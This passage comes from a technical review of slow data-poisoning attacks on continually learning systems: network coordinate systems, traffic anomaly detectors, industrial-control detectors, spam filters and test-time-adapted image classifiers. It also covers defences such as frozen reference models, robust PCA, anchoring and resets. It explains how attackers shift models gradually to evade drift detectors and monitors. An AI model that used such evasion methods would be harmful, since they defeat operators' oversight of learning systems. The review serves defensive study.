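Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the model in use. To withstand an attacker, a monitor needs at least one source of evidence that the model's updates cannot alter. The inputs are one such source, but they don't reveal a change that affects only the labels.

The operator can also detect drift by comparing the live model with a frozen copy that processes the same inputs. The live model makes the predictions and keeps learning, so the operator keeps the accuracy that a static model would lose. In the spam example, the frozen filter would still reject the watch advertisements after the live filter had begun to accept them. The two would disagree on 2% of all messages, and the monitor could detect this without labels. However, like a fixed reference window, a frozen copy also reacts to drift that no attacker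 caused, and the operator would have to replace it from time to time.

Labels from a source the attacker cannot reach provide a third check. *ExLightNet*, a design for detecting intrusions in sensor networks, deploys a retrained model only if it outperforms the current one on validation data. Its evaluation did not include drift or an attack. The rule would block a poisoned model only if the validation data were clean and included the kind of input the attacker had targeted. If the attacker had also influenced the validation labels, the poisoned model could appear better.

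The timing of the check also matters. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers attacks on models that predict the results of an agent's actions. One of its defences compares each new record with a reference model's predictions before training, and another uses a CUSUM rule calibrated on clean data. The paper describes monitoring after deployment as a late defence, because the model may do harm before anyone examines it.

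Minato and colleagues have suggested but not tested a system in which the external monitor controls the model's updates. The system would have to slow or store the existing trees' ordinary updates until the monitor raises an alarm, as well as block tree replacement, because the existing trees do most of the learning. The errors would then last long enough for the monitor to count them. But the alarm would release the stored data into the model, so the system would have to check that data first. Otherwise, an attacker could fake a drift to get harmful data into the model.

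## Evidence from network, industrial and malware detectors

Researchers have tested slow attacks on several kinds of detector besides the web-traffic filter that Kloft and Laskov studied. In most of these tests, the attacker had to pass the system's own check for abnormal data, and no separate drift detector compared old data with new. A few attackers were enough to disrupt a network coordinate system and to blind an internet traffic monitor, but a detector of sabotage at a water treatment plant resisted most attempts.

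### Network coordinates

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran their frog-boiling attack on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, with 200 to 600 machines available at a time. The machines used Vivaldi, a method that places computers on a map so that the distances between them match the measured network delays as closely as possible. Vivaldi treats each pair of computers as if they were joined by a spring whose natural length is the delay between them. The spring pushes the computers apart if they are closer on the map than that length and pulls them together if they are farther apart.

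Every 10 seconds, each machine asked a random peer for its position. Two filters, which Zage and Nita-Rotaru had proposed in 2007, determined whether the machine used the answer. The first compared the peer's stated error, its movement since its last report and the measured delay with values from the last 64 updates, a sliding reference. The second compared five similar quantities with values from the machine's whole lifetime, a growing reference. Both filters measured how far a peer had moved since its last report but not how far it had moved since the start, so a peer that kept moving by the same small amount in the same direction looked normal to both.

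Chan-Tin and colleagues measured the damage by the relative error, the gap between the predicted and the actual delay, divided by the actual delay. Without attackers, the median relative error was 0.11. With 5% of the machines malicious, they report a median of 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14 hours. For comparison, they tried the older random-position attack on a system with no filters. With 11% of the machines malicious, the error stayed between 0.20 and 0.23.

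The 14-hour figure is consistent with the paper's detailed results, but the two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with them. In the main experiment, the attackers moved their reported positions by 2 milliseconds at a time. Even with 11% of the machines malicious, the median error was only 0.25 after more than six hours of the attack. In a separate test with the same step size, the error took four hours to start rising. The attack clearly works within a day, but two hours may be too optimistic for an attacker who controls 5% of the machines.

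That separate test also shows that step size matters. With steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds, the error began to rise after two hours instead of four. After sixteen hours, it had reached 0.6 with steps of 10 milliseconds but only 0.4 with steps of 50 or 100, and steps of 250 milliseconds failed. The attack therefore worked best at a pace several times faster than in the main experiment, and going much faster than that made it less effective.

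A small share of attackers can reach most of the network because every machine updates its position using all the peers on a list of up to 32. If 5% of the machines are malicious and peers are chosen at random, a full list has about an 81% chance of containing at least one attacker.

The same method can also target a single victim or split the network. In one variant, malicious machines report positions very close to the victim's, so that the victim prefers them, for example as a source of files. With 11% of the machines malicious, one of them was the victim's nearest neighbour 41% of the time after about six hours and almost 60% after a day. In another variant, the malicious machines push one group of machines in one direction and the rest in the opposite direction. Making 6% of the machines malicious was enough to split the network, though the two groups took about six hours to start separating.

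### Trusted machines and witnesses

Two other defences relied on more than a machine's own recent history. Kaafar and colleagues had proposed designating some machines as trusted. These exchange data only with each other and use it to calibrate a Kalman filter, which predicts how large the error in the next report should be. The other machines reject reports whose error differs too much from the prediction.

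Chan-Tin and colleagues simulated this defence with 8% of the machines trusted, and tried to split the network. When 20% of the machines were malicious, the average distance from a machine to the centre of the other group grew to 2.2 times the distance to the centre of its own. The filter flagged very few of the false reports. The trusted machines supplied only the filter's settings, and the ordinary machines still took positions from untrusted peers, so the trusted machines didn't prevent the attack. The median relative error did not change, which means that most predicted delays stayed about as accurate as before, but also that an operator who monitored only that figure would not have noticed the split.

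The other defence, a reputation system called Veracity, gives each machine seven witnesses. When a machine reports a new position, its witnesses measure their delay to that machine and compare the result with the map. The report passes if at least four of them find a relative error below 0.4. Seven random peers then check whether accepting the report would make the map noticeably worse.

Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked Veracity on PlanetLab with steps of 15 milliseconds. With 15% of the machines malicious, the separation ratio reached 3 in less than three hours and was still rising, and no check failed. Veracity's 40% tolerance leaves plenty of room for small false reports. The witnesses also judge a report by its distance from their own positions, which the attack is moving too.

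### A classifier trained on past attacks

Becker, Seibert and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, trained a classifier to recognise the attack. They tracked the network-wide median of the error that each machine estimates for its own position. They described each moment by seven numbers, including this median and its change over the last one, two, three and four steps. A decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, then labelled each moment "attack" or "no attack".

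In simulations with 1,740 machines, 10% of them malicious, the tree correctly labelled about 99% of the moments during frog-boiling attacks and raised false alarms in about 1% of the clean moments. On PlanetLab, with 500 machines, the rates were 97% and 4%. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, was close to useless in the simulations, with a detection rate of 68% and a false alarm rate of 64%.

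Becker and colleagues also slowed the simulated attack by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. The detection rate stayed around 98% and the false alarm rate around 2%. These results are doubtful evidence that the classifier can detect slow attacks, because in each run the first 30% of the time was clean and the attack filled the rest. The median error also changes as a newly started network settles, so the classifier could have scored well by learning to tell early moments from late ones. That would explain why making the attack a thousand times slower hardly affected the results.

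The test also split the moments of each run at random into training and test data. The classifier had therefore trained on correctly labeled moments from just before and after the ones it had to judge, and an operator facing a new attack would not have such examples.

When Becker and colleagues ran several kinds of attack one after another, the false alarm rate depended heavily on how much clean data the run contained. The table gives the results for one type of decision tree on six such sequences:

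| Share of the run without an attack | False alarm rate in simulation | False alarm rate on PlanetLab |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 52% |
| 7.5% | 42% | 65% |
| 22.5% | 5% | 31% |
| 27.5% | 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 12% |

The classifier therefore needs a long period correctly labelled as clean. A gradual-shift attack makes this difficult because nobody knows when the attack began.

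### Newton's fixed reference points

The second reply did not learn what normal behaviour looks like. Seibert, Becker and colleagues, in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, built a version of Vivaldi called Newton. Since Vivaldi imitates a system of masses and springs, honest machines should approximately obey the laws of motion, and Newton discards reports that break them. It makes three checks:

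- **The centre stays still.** All machines start at the origin of the map, and the forces between them should balance. If the average position of a machine's randomly chosen peers is more than 20 milliseconds from the origin, the machine works out which peer contributed most to the shift and ignores it.
- **Neighbours move alike.** Two machines that are physically close should feel similar forces. If a nearby peer ends up more than 35 milliseconds from where those forces should have taken it, Newton rejects its report.
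- **Forces fade.** As the map settles, the springs should relax. Newton ignores a peer whose pull is much stronger than the median pull.

The first check measures the total distance from a fixed starting point, which the older filters ignored. In a simulated frog-boiling attack with 10% of the machines malicious, the centre drifted to about (13, 15), almost 20 milliseconds from the origin. Newton then began rejecting the attackers' reports, and the drift stopped. Under the same attack, the centre of unprotected Vivaldi moved hundreds of milliseconds. A slower attack would not have helped the attackers, because the limit applies to the total shift.

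The frog-boiling attack had no effect on Newton's accuracy on PlanetLab, but those runs lasted only 30 minutes. The simulations are a better test of a slow attack because they continued it for about 18 hours. In them, Newton stayed accurate until more than half of the machines were malicious, at which point the attackers could begin to influence the median used by the third check.

Seibert and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the rules. When 30% of the machines pushed each check to just below its limit, the prediction error hardly rose. Attackers who move in opposite directions can keep the centre still and so pass the first check, but the other two checks stopped them. In a new attack, the malicious machines rotated slowly around the origin, which leaves the centre in place and can pass all three checks if the rotation is slow enough. This attack made the positions less stable,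 but they were still at least as stable as in ordinary Vivaldi without an attack, and accuracy fell only slightly.

The usual drawback of a fixed reference is that the detector also reacts to honest drift. To test whether Newton did, Seibert and colleagues ran it for four days on 350 machines with no attackers. Although 12% of the routes between machines changed, the median prediction error still fell from 6 to 3 milliseconds. Newton could tolerate these changes because a new route alters the distances between some machines but should not move the map as a whole. Few other learners have a quantity that honest drift does not change. In fraud detection or malware classification, no law of motion determines where the average customer or program should be.

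### Traffic in a backbone network

Rubinstein and colleagues tested their attack on traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network that connected 12 sites in the United States. The data included the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. The detector used principal component analysis to find the four patterns that best described a week of normal traffic. It then split new traffic into a part that fitted those patterns and a remainder, and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

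The attacker controlled one site and planned a denial-of-service attack that would overwhelm a target with traffic along a route from that site. In the week before, the attacker added highly variable junk traffic, which tilted one of the four patterns towards that route. The later flood therefore fitted the patterns better and left a smaller remainder.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic along the route for one week doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The attackers did best when they added more junk when traffic was already high, which required them to know the traffic leaving their own site. In the slow version, the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, after which a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

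The higher figure reflects both the slower pace and a larger total increase in traffic. If the 5% increases compound, the three-week attacker raises traffic to about 16% above its original level, compared with 10% for the one-week attacker. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a separate study by the same research group, concludes that the slow schedule greatly reduces the junk traffic needed and makes the poisoning only moderately longer.

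The traffic detector itself was the check that the attacker had to pass. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) tracked how much of the junk traffic the detector rejected each week. The miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks when the junk traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, but the same rise took many weeks at 1% or 2%.

### Antidote

Rubinstein and colleagues found that giving the detector more than four patterns did not protect it. They then changed how the detector finds the patterns. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies the poisoning attacks further and presents this defence, which is also called Antidote.

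Antidote replaces ordinary principal component analysis with a robust version, PCA-Grid, and uses a new rule for setting the alarm level. The ordinary method measures variation by squared distances, so a few extreme readings can determine a pattern's direction. PCA-Grid uses a measure of spread that extreme readings affect much less. It would have been impractical with the usual alarm rule, which Nelson shows would have classified too much normal traffic as abnormal.

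Without poisoning, Antidote and the original detector performed about equally well. After a week in which the attacker added 10% to the traffic, Nelson found that the original detector had become much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while Antidote had become only slightly worse. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, likewise report that the robust detector resists poisoning and has a significantly lower false positive rate than the original when both learn from poisoned data.

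Nelson also shows that the original detector was weaker on some routes than others. Two of the 144 possible routes, which connected Chicago and Los Angeles, were especially easy to attack because the normal patterns already accounted for most of their traffic, so a flood there left a small remainder even without poisoning. PCA-Grid removed this weakness, but traffic on the link where Washington joined the network stayed moderately vulnerable, as it had been before. An average miss rate can therefore understate the risk, since an attacker may be free to choose the route.

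### Industrial control systems

A plant's attack detector usually has to keep learning, because pumps wear out and operating conditions change. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this continual learning in a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the detector raises an alert when the difference between a reading and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

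The data came from SWaT, a small but complete water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. In a typical attack, the attacker falsifies a sensor reading so that a full tank appears to be low, and the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The poisoner tried to train the detector in advance to classify such readings as normal.

Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and controlled a sensor. The controller and the detector both received the false readings. After each batch of poisoned readings, the detector retrained only on data that had not raised an alert, so the attacker had to change the readings gradually. The retrained detector also had to keep accepting clean data, since a burst of false alarms would have exposed the attack.

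The first experiments used artificial signals, mostly simple waves that ranged from −1 to 1. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needed grew roughly in proportion to both the size of the change to be hidden and the amount of training data. The centroid detector with a fixed memory follows the same rule, i = nD. But with the autoencoder, the largest change the attacker could hide was 0.4, even with more poisoned examples than clean ones. When the detector processed the signal in short overlapping pieces, as industrial detectors usually do, the attacker couldn't hide any significant increase at the peak of the wave.

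This matters because real sabotage often pushes a reading beyond its normal extremes. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten SWaT attacks that falsified sensor readings. On a scale where normal readings lie between 0 and 1, one attack set a water level to 1.814. The attacker could not hide any of the ten at full size. They then reduced the attacks, and the detector accepted four of the smaller versions:

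| False reading | Original size | Largest size accepted | Poisoned sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 3: level falls slowly | 0.893 | 0.551 | 2 |
| Tank 4: level set too low | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tank 1: level set too high | 0.582 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Tank 1: level set too low | 1.213 | 0.41 | 1 |

In the second row, the reduced attack stayed below the alert threshold of 0.2 from the start, so its success wasn't due to poisoning. When Kravchik and Shabtai lowered the threshold to 0.1, the detector caught the attack and poisoning could not hide it. The other three attacks took only one or two poisoned sequences, so they were barely gradual. In those three, the detector modelled only two of the plant's signals, and adding two related signals prevented the poisoning completely.

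The extra signals help because they constrain each other. If a tank's level appears to fall while water flows in and none flows out, the detector can detect the contradiction. To treat the false level as normal, it would have to unlearn a relation that holds in every clean reading, and it would then reconstruct clean readings badly. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the network's small size also helped, because it had too few adjustable parameters to learn an exception without disrupting what it had already learned. The centroid detector has no comparable protection, because its whole accepted region moves with the average.

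The test favoured the attacker in some respects. The training set was only ten times as long as the attack, and a longer one would have required more poison. The experiments also used recorded data, so the plant never responded to the false readings. In a real plant, the controller would act on them, and the other sensors would record the effects. The results show only that two search methods failed to find a better attack. Unlike Kloft and Laskov's bounds, they do not set an upper limit on what an attack can achieve.

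### What changed in the later study

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) used the same two search methods as the 2020 paper, but presented them as the first demonstration that such poisoning is possible. It reported that the methods were effective on both artificial and real plant data. This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, which had already hidden reduced versions of three attacks. In both papers, the attacker knows everything about the detector, falsifies readings that the controller also receives, and has to avoid alerts throughout. The later paper puts more emphasis on what the attacker could do and less on the attacker's limits.

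The 2020 remedy of adding related sensors works only if the attacker cannot falsify those as well. In the later paper, Kravchik and colleagues point out that related sensors often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so an attacker who can tamper with one may be able to tamper with all of them. Backup sensors protect a plant against faults, which rarely affect every device in the same way, but not against an attacker who targets the whole group.

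The 2021 detector raises an alarm only if the error exceeds the threshold for W consecutive readings. This prevents brief spikes from causing false alarms, but a single reading below the threshold also prevents an alarm for every run of W readings that contains it. A large W therefore makes it easier for an attacker to avoid an alarm, so the operator has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks when choosing W.

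Switching off retraining would stop the poisoning, but Kravchik and colleagues cite evidence that this may not be practical. The signals drifted so much between two datasets recorded at different times on the same test plant that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer.

### Malware and spam

The malware study by Yang, Lie and Papernot is the only one here in which the attacker had to deceive both a classifier and a separate drift detector at once, though the attack was not gradual. They found that larger changes to the programs, or more poisoned programs, could make the attack less successful, just as larger steps did not always help in the network coordinate experiments.

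Laboratory studies can't show whether anyone attempts such attacks in practice, but Nelson's thesis offers a little evidence from real email. It reproduces four messages that closely resemble attacks his group had designed against the spam filter SpamBayes. In a "dictionary attack", the attacker sends messages containing a wide range of words. When users mark these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate the words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. This attack made SpamBayes useless when attack messages were 1% of its training messages.

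None of the four real messages advertised anything, so the sender had no obvious reason to want people to read them. Three consisted largely of rare words, and Nelson thinks that training a filter on them would probably make it treat those words as signs of spam. The fourth repeated its words more often, perhaps to get past a rule in another filter, SpamAssassin, against messages with too many different words.

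The messages are suggestive, but the senders' intent is unknown. Meaningless text might also come from a spammer with faulty software or from someone checking which addresses accept mail. Four separate messages also can't establish the pace of an attack, so they are not evidence of a slow one. A sender who wanted to poison SpamBayes would have had little reason to go slowly, since the order of its training messages makes no difference.

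## Evidence from neural networks updated after deployment

An attacker can influence a neural network that uses test-time adaptation just by sending inputs, because the method needs no outside labels. Researchers have measured the resulting damage in image classifiers and in networks that learn a sequence of tasks. None of these experiments tested a slow attack against a running drift detector, so they don't show whether the damage would go unnoticed. They also don't measure how far users could shift a language model trained on their ratings, or an agent that keeps memories from one job to the next.

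### How a wrong guess reinforces itself

Many forms of test-time adaptation descend from a method called Tent, which adjusts a network so that its predictions become more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. After each batch of inputs, Tent changes some of the network's parameters slightly to lower H.

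With two classes, the network in effect computes a score z and gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so a step that lowers the entropy moves z further from zero without changing its sign. If the network assigns a 60% probability of "dog" to an image of a cat, the update raises that probability.

The network uses the same parameters for every input, so the update also affects its predictions for other cats that look similar. It now misclassifies some of them as dogs and learns from those mistakes too. Eventually it may stop predicting cats at all. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) define a model as collapsed in *R.I.P* when its probability of predicting some class falls to zero although inputs of that class keep arriving. They regard this state as permanent unless the operator restores the original parameters.

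### Collapse without an attacker

Data that no attacker has altered can cause the same failure. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a long test called CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions) from ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied two kinds of corruption to each image and slowly strengthened one while weakening the other. They chose the strengths so that a network that never adapts would keep roughly the same accuracy throughout. A large fall in accuracy during the test therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images.

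Each run contained 7.5 million images, which is about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. Press and colleagues compared the results with those on an older test a tenth as long, in which the corruptions change abruptly. The table gives average accuracy in percent for several methods:

| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
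| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA trains on labels produced by a slowly changing average of its own past versions. ETA learns only from predictions that are confident and differ from the average of its recent predictions. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. Press and colleagues proposed RDumb as a deliberately simple baseline that runs ETA and resets the model to its original parameters every 1,000 updates.

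At all three difficulty levels of CCC, CoTTA is less accurate than a network that never adapts, and ETA is less accurate at two of them, although both methods appear safe on the shorter test. Press and colleagues use "collapse" broadly, for any model whose accuracy falls below that of its unadapted original. EATA avoided collapse in these runs but not with a vision transformer, a different type of network, where it scored 38.5% on the medium level and the unadapted network scored 42.0%.

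These runs had slow drift but no attacker and no drift detector. Because models collapsed without an attacker, an operator who finds a collapsed model can't conclude that someone caused it. The runs also show that a method can survive thousands of updates and then fail, whereas most attack studies are far shorter.

### Resubmitting the model's own mistakes

Hoang and colleagues' attack speeds up this process. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends images and sees the predicted labels, without knowing the network's parameters, the adaptation method or what other users send. The attacker needs a set of labelled images to recognise the network's mistakes. They choose a victim class, collect genuine, unaltered images of that class that the network has misclassified, and send them again in later batches.

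To find out why this works, Hoang and colleagues simulated a very simple learner with two groups of points on a line. The groups followed bell curves centred on −1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner placed a boundary between them. Over 120 updates, the learner collapsed only if two conditions held:

- **The learner received only mistakes.** The attacker supplied points from the victim group that lay on the wrong side of the boundary.
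- **The learner trained on altered copies.** Many adaptation methods flip, shift or recolour each image at random and train on the results, a practice called augmentation. In the simulation, random noise played this role.

Together, these conditions keep the boundary moving. The copies of a misjudged point scatter around it, and some land on the victim's side of the boundary. The learner gives them the same wrong label as the original, so it moves the boundary to include them. This puts more of the victim's points on the wrong side, which gives the attacker new misjudged points to send. Without the copies, the boundary moved but the class did not disappear.

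For the main experiments, the attacker sent 500 batches of 64 images to networks running seven adaptation methods. The test sets were corrupted versions of three standard collections, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Hoang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times with different victim classes. The table gives the error rate in percent without and with the attack, averaged over all classes and all 500 updates:

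| Method | CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 → 47.0 | 36.3 → 46.2 | 74.4 → 81.7 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 → 58.7 | 37.5 → 53.5 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2 | 28.9 → 47.3 | 70.6 → 75.4 |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0 | 36.1 → 56.9 | 77.4 → 79.8 |
| RMT | 28.7 → 35.0 | 33.7 → 41.6 | 71.8 → 75.0 |
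| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 42.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 75.2 → 75.9 |

Hoang and colleagues single out CoTTA and EATA as the most resilient. That is fair for CoTTA, whose error never rose by more than a tenth of its original value over 500 hostile updates. But EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 45%, a larger increase than that of PeTTA or RMT. CoTTA also did worse than the unadapted network on CIFAR-100-C even before the attack, and on CCC it collapsed over 117,000 updates without an attacker.

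Every attacked network made more errors on CIFAR-100-C than one that had never adapted, but fewer on CIFAR-10-C, where adapting was still better than freezing the model. These figures include the early updates, before much damage had built up, so the error at the end of an attack was probably higher.

The damage also spread beyond the victim class. With 100 classes, misclassifying every image in one class would add at most one percentage point to the average error, but TRIBE's error rose by more than 20 points. Reusing mistakes may not explain all of this, because the attacker's batches contained images from only one class, and a network that adapts to such a lopsided stream may lose accuracy on the others regardless. The comparison runs without an attack don't separate the two causes.

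The attack resembles a gradual-shift attack because its inputs share a direction and cause harm collectively. However, no drift detector or other check was in place, and the attacker supplied every input for 500 updates, a total of 32,000 images. A detector that compared those batches with earlier traffic would probably have detected the change immediately. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to control the input stream for a long time, and they did not test an attacker who controls only part of it.

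### Attacks that use the other inputs in a batch

Two earlier attacks exploited the way test-time adaptation lets one user's inputs affect another user's results. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) targeted batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A conventional network uses averages and standard deviations stored during training, but most adaptation methods recompute them from the current batch.

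Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among honest images, and an attacker supplies 5% of the batch with images in which the feature is around 10. The batch average rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. An honest image with a value of 1 is now rescaled to 0.21, whereas without the attack it would have stayed at 1. The attacker has changed how the network processes that image without altering the image itself.

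Wu and colleagues controlled 5% of the images in a batch and made the network give a chosen wrong label to a chosen image more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C. Their attacker knew the network's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attack was not gradual. In most experiments, they designed the malicious images to act only through the recomputed averages, which apply only to the current batch.

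Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, targeted the parameters instead. One target was TTT (test-time training), which rotates each new image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, has the network predict the angle, and adjusts the part of the network that this task shares with the main one. Ten malicious images reduced such a network's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When malicious images made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points.

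Cong and colleagues' attacker knows roughly what kind of data the victim trained on and builds a substitute network from similar data, without seeing the victim's parameters or outputs. Hoang and colleagues describe both of these attacks as needing full knowledge of the model, which overstates what this one requires. Cong and colleagues' attack was abrupt, and they did not test whether a drift detector would have detected it.

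### The same attacks with less help

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such results overstate the danger. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the network's original parameters but not the adapted ones, can't see other users' inputs, and has to attack while the system is in normal use. The attacker also can't query the model repeatedly to refine an image, because every query counts as part of the attack and changes the model.

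Under these rules, the older attacks were much less effective. Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 19.7% without an attack, 26.0% under an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack, and 33.8% under one based on Cong and colleagues' attack. Su and colleagues then designed two new attacks. One creates inputs for which the network's predictions are very uncertain, because Tent makes large adjustments in response to them. The other creates inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, spread evenly over the classes so that no single label stands out.

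The first of these raised Tent's error to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a network that never adapts. The second raised EATA's error from 18.0% to 45.2%. But CoTTA and ROID both started at about 16.4%, and no attack in the main comparison raised CoTTA's error above 18.4% or ROID's above 19.2%. On ImageNet-C their errors rose more, by around six percentage points under the most effective attack.

Su and colleagues also compared attackers who spread their inputs evenly over the stream with attackers who sent them in a short burst. Bursts worked slightly better. For the attack that uses uncertain inputs, the average error over seven adaptation methods was 36.3% with even spacing and 36.8% with bursts. An attacker would therefore have lost little by avoiding a sudden rise in traffic. However, every malicious image was at full strength from the start and no drift detector was running, so the experiment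 did not test a gradual-shift attack.

To see what protected the stronger methods, Su and colleagues began with plain entropy minimisation and added safeguards one at a time. The table gives the error in percent on CIFAR-10-C:

| Safeguards | Confidently misjudged inputs | Uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Ignore uncertain inputs | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| The same, plus augmentation | 24.0 | 20.1 |
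| The same, plus averaging over past versions | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Augmentation provided most of the remaining protection against Su and colleagues' attack, although it was a condition for collapse in Hoang and colleagues' attack. Su and colleagues' attacker adds faint, carefully calculated noise to each image, and flipping or recolouring the image disrupts that noise. Hoang and colleagues' attacker sends real images that the network misclassifies without any added noise, so it misclassifies altered copies too. ROID was among the most robust methods against calculated noise, but its error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 64% when the attacker reused genuine images. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't establish that a method is safe.

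### Keeping the predictions looking normal

An operator without labels can still monitor the model's predictions, for instance to see whether one label has suddenly become common. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack designed with such monitoring in mind. It works like a backdoor, in which a trigger such as a small patch makes the network give the attacker's chosen label.

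The attacker knows the original network and sends images with calculated noise in the same batch as the victim's images. On CIFAR-10-C, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to between 79% and 96% of the images with a trigger, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without an attack, it gave that label to about 3%. The attack works within that batch, so it is not gradual.

Nguyen and Nguyen calculated how much the attack changed the model's predictions on other images, but they did not run a detector. One of their measures tracks the spread of the model's uncertainty, and another tracks how often its prediction changes for an altered copy of an image. In 99.9% of the steps in which they refined the noise, the change that would have made the attack more effective conflicted with the change that would have made it less visible.

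| Version of the attack | Success rate | Change in uncertainty | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
| Success and stealth, weighted equally | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.8 |
| Final version, success first | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

By these two measures, the final version is hardly stealthier than one that ignores stealth. Its advantage is that it changes the mix of predicted labels less than an older attack that affects whole classes does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the older attack.

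Lorden's formula gives a rough estimate of how much that difference affects detection time. Suppose a detector reads only the predicted labels, knows both sets of frequencies and is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 predictions. It needs about 9.2 nats of evidence, so it would detect the older attack within about 300 predictions and the newer one after about 1,500. The newer attack is harder to detect, but can still be detected if it continues for that long. A real detector would need more predictions.

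### Slower updates, anchors and resets

The remedies for collapse limit how the parameters can move, and a slow attack would affect each of them differently. Many methods keep two copies of the network. A student learns from each batch, and a teacher follows it by the rule

θ_t = αθ_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ′_t,

where θ_t stands for the teacher's parameters, θ′_t for the student's, and α is a number just below 1. The teacher moves slowly, so a few bad batches have little effect on it.

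Suppose an attack moves the student by the same small amount at every update, and α = 0.999, the value Su and colleagues used. After 500 updates, the teacher has covered about 21% of the student's distance. After 10,000 updates it has covered 90%, because a moving average follows a steady drift with a lag that levels off, here at about 1,000 updates. Averaging therefore protects well only against short attacks.

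The published results are consistent with this account, though nobody has tested an attacker who shifts the input slowly. Hoang and colleagues found that slower updates reduced the damage from their attack but did not prevent it. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, CoTTA's averaging cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose again to about 41% when they designed the malicious images to survive blurring, cropping and flipping. Averaging also did not keep CoTTA from collapsing over a long run on CCC, where no attacker caused the drift.

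Anchoring pulls the parameters back towards their original values θ_0. In ROID, the operator mixes the original network into the current one after each update:

θ_t = αθ_0 + (1 − α)θ′_t.

Here α is small. If each update starts from the previous result and an attack pushes a parameter by g every time, the parameter settles at a distance of g(1 − α)/α from its original value, where the push balances the pull back toward that value. With α = 0.01, this distance is 99g, however long the attack lasts. Honest data similarly limit how far an attacker can move a centroid detector, but here the pull does not depend on other users.

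A ceiling helps only if it lies below the point where serious damage begins, and the damage to ROID from reused mistakes suggests that it may not. Hoang and colleagues also tried three ways of adding a pull towards the original network to a simpler method. All three reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Anchoring made a large difference when the drift was not an attack. EATA, which differs from ETA only in its penalty for moving away from the original parameters, scored 35.4% on the medium level of CCC, compared with 1.1% for ETA. On the shorter test, the penalty lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

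A reset removes everything the model has learned since deployment, including whatever an attacker has taught it. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 updates, so an attack that needs 10,000 updates to do harm would never finish. But the schedule would not stop Hoang and colleagues' attacker, who needs only 500 updates and can finish between two resets. More frequent resets could stop shorter attacks, but they would also give the model less time to benefit from adapting.

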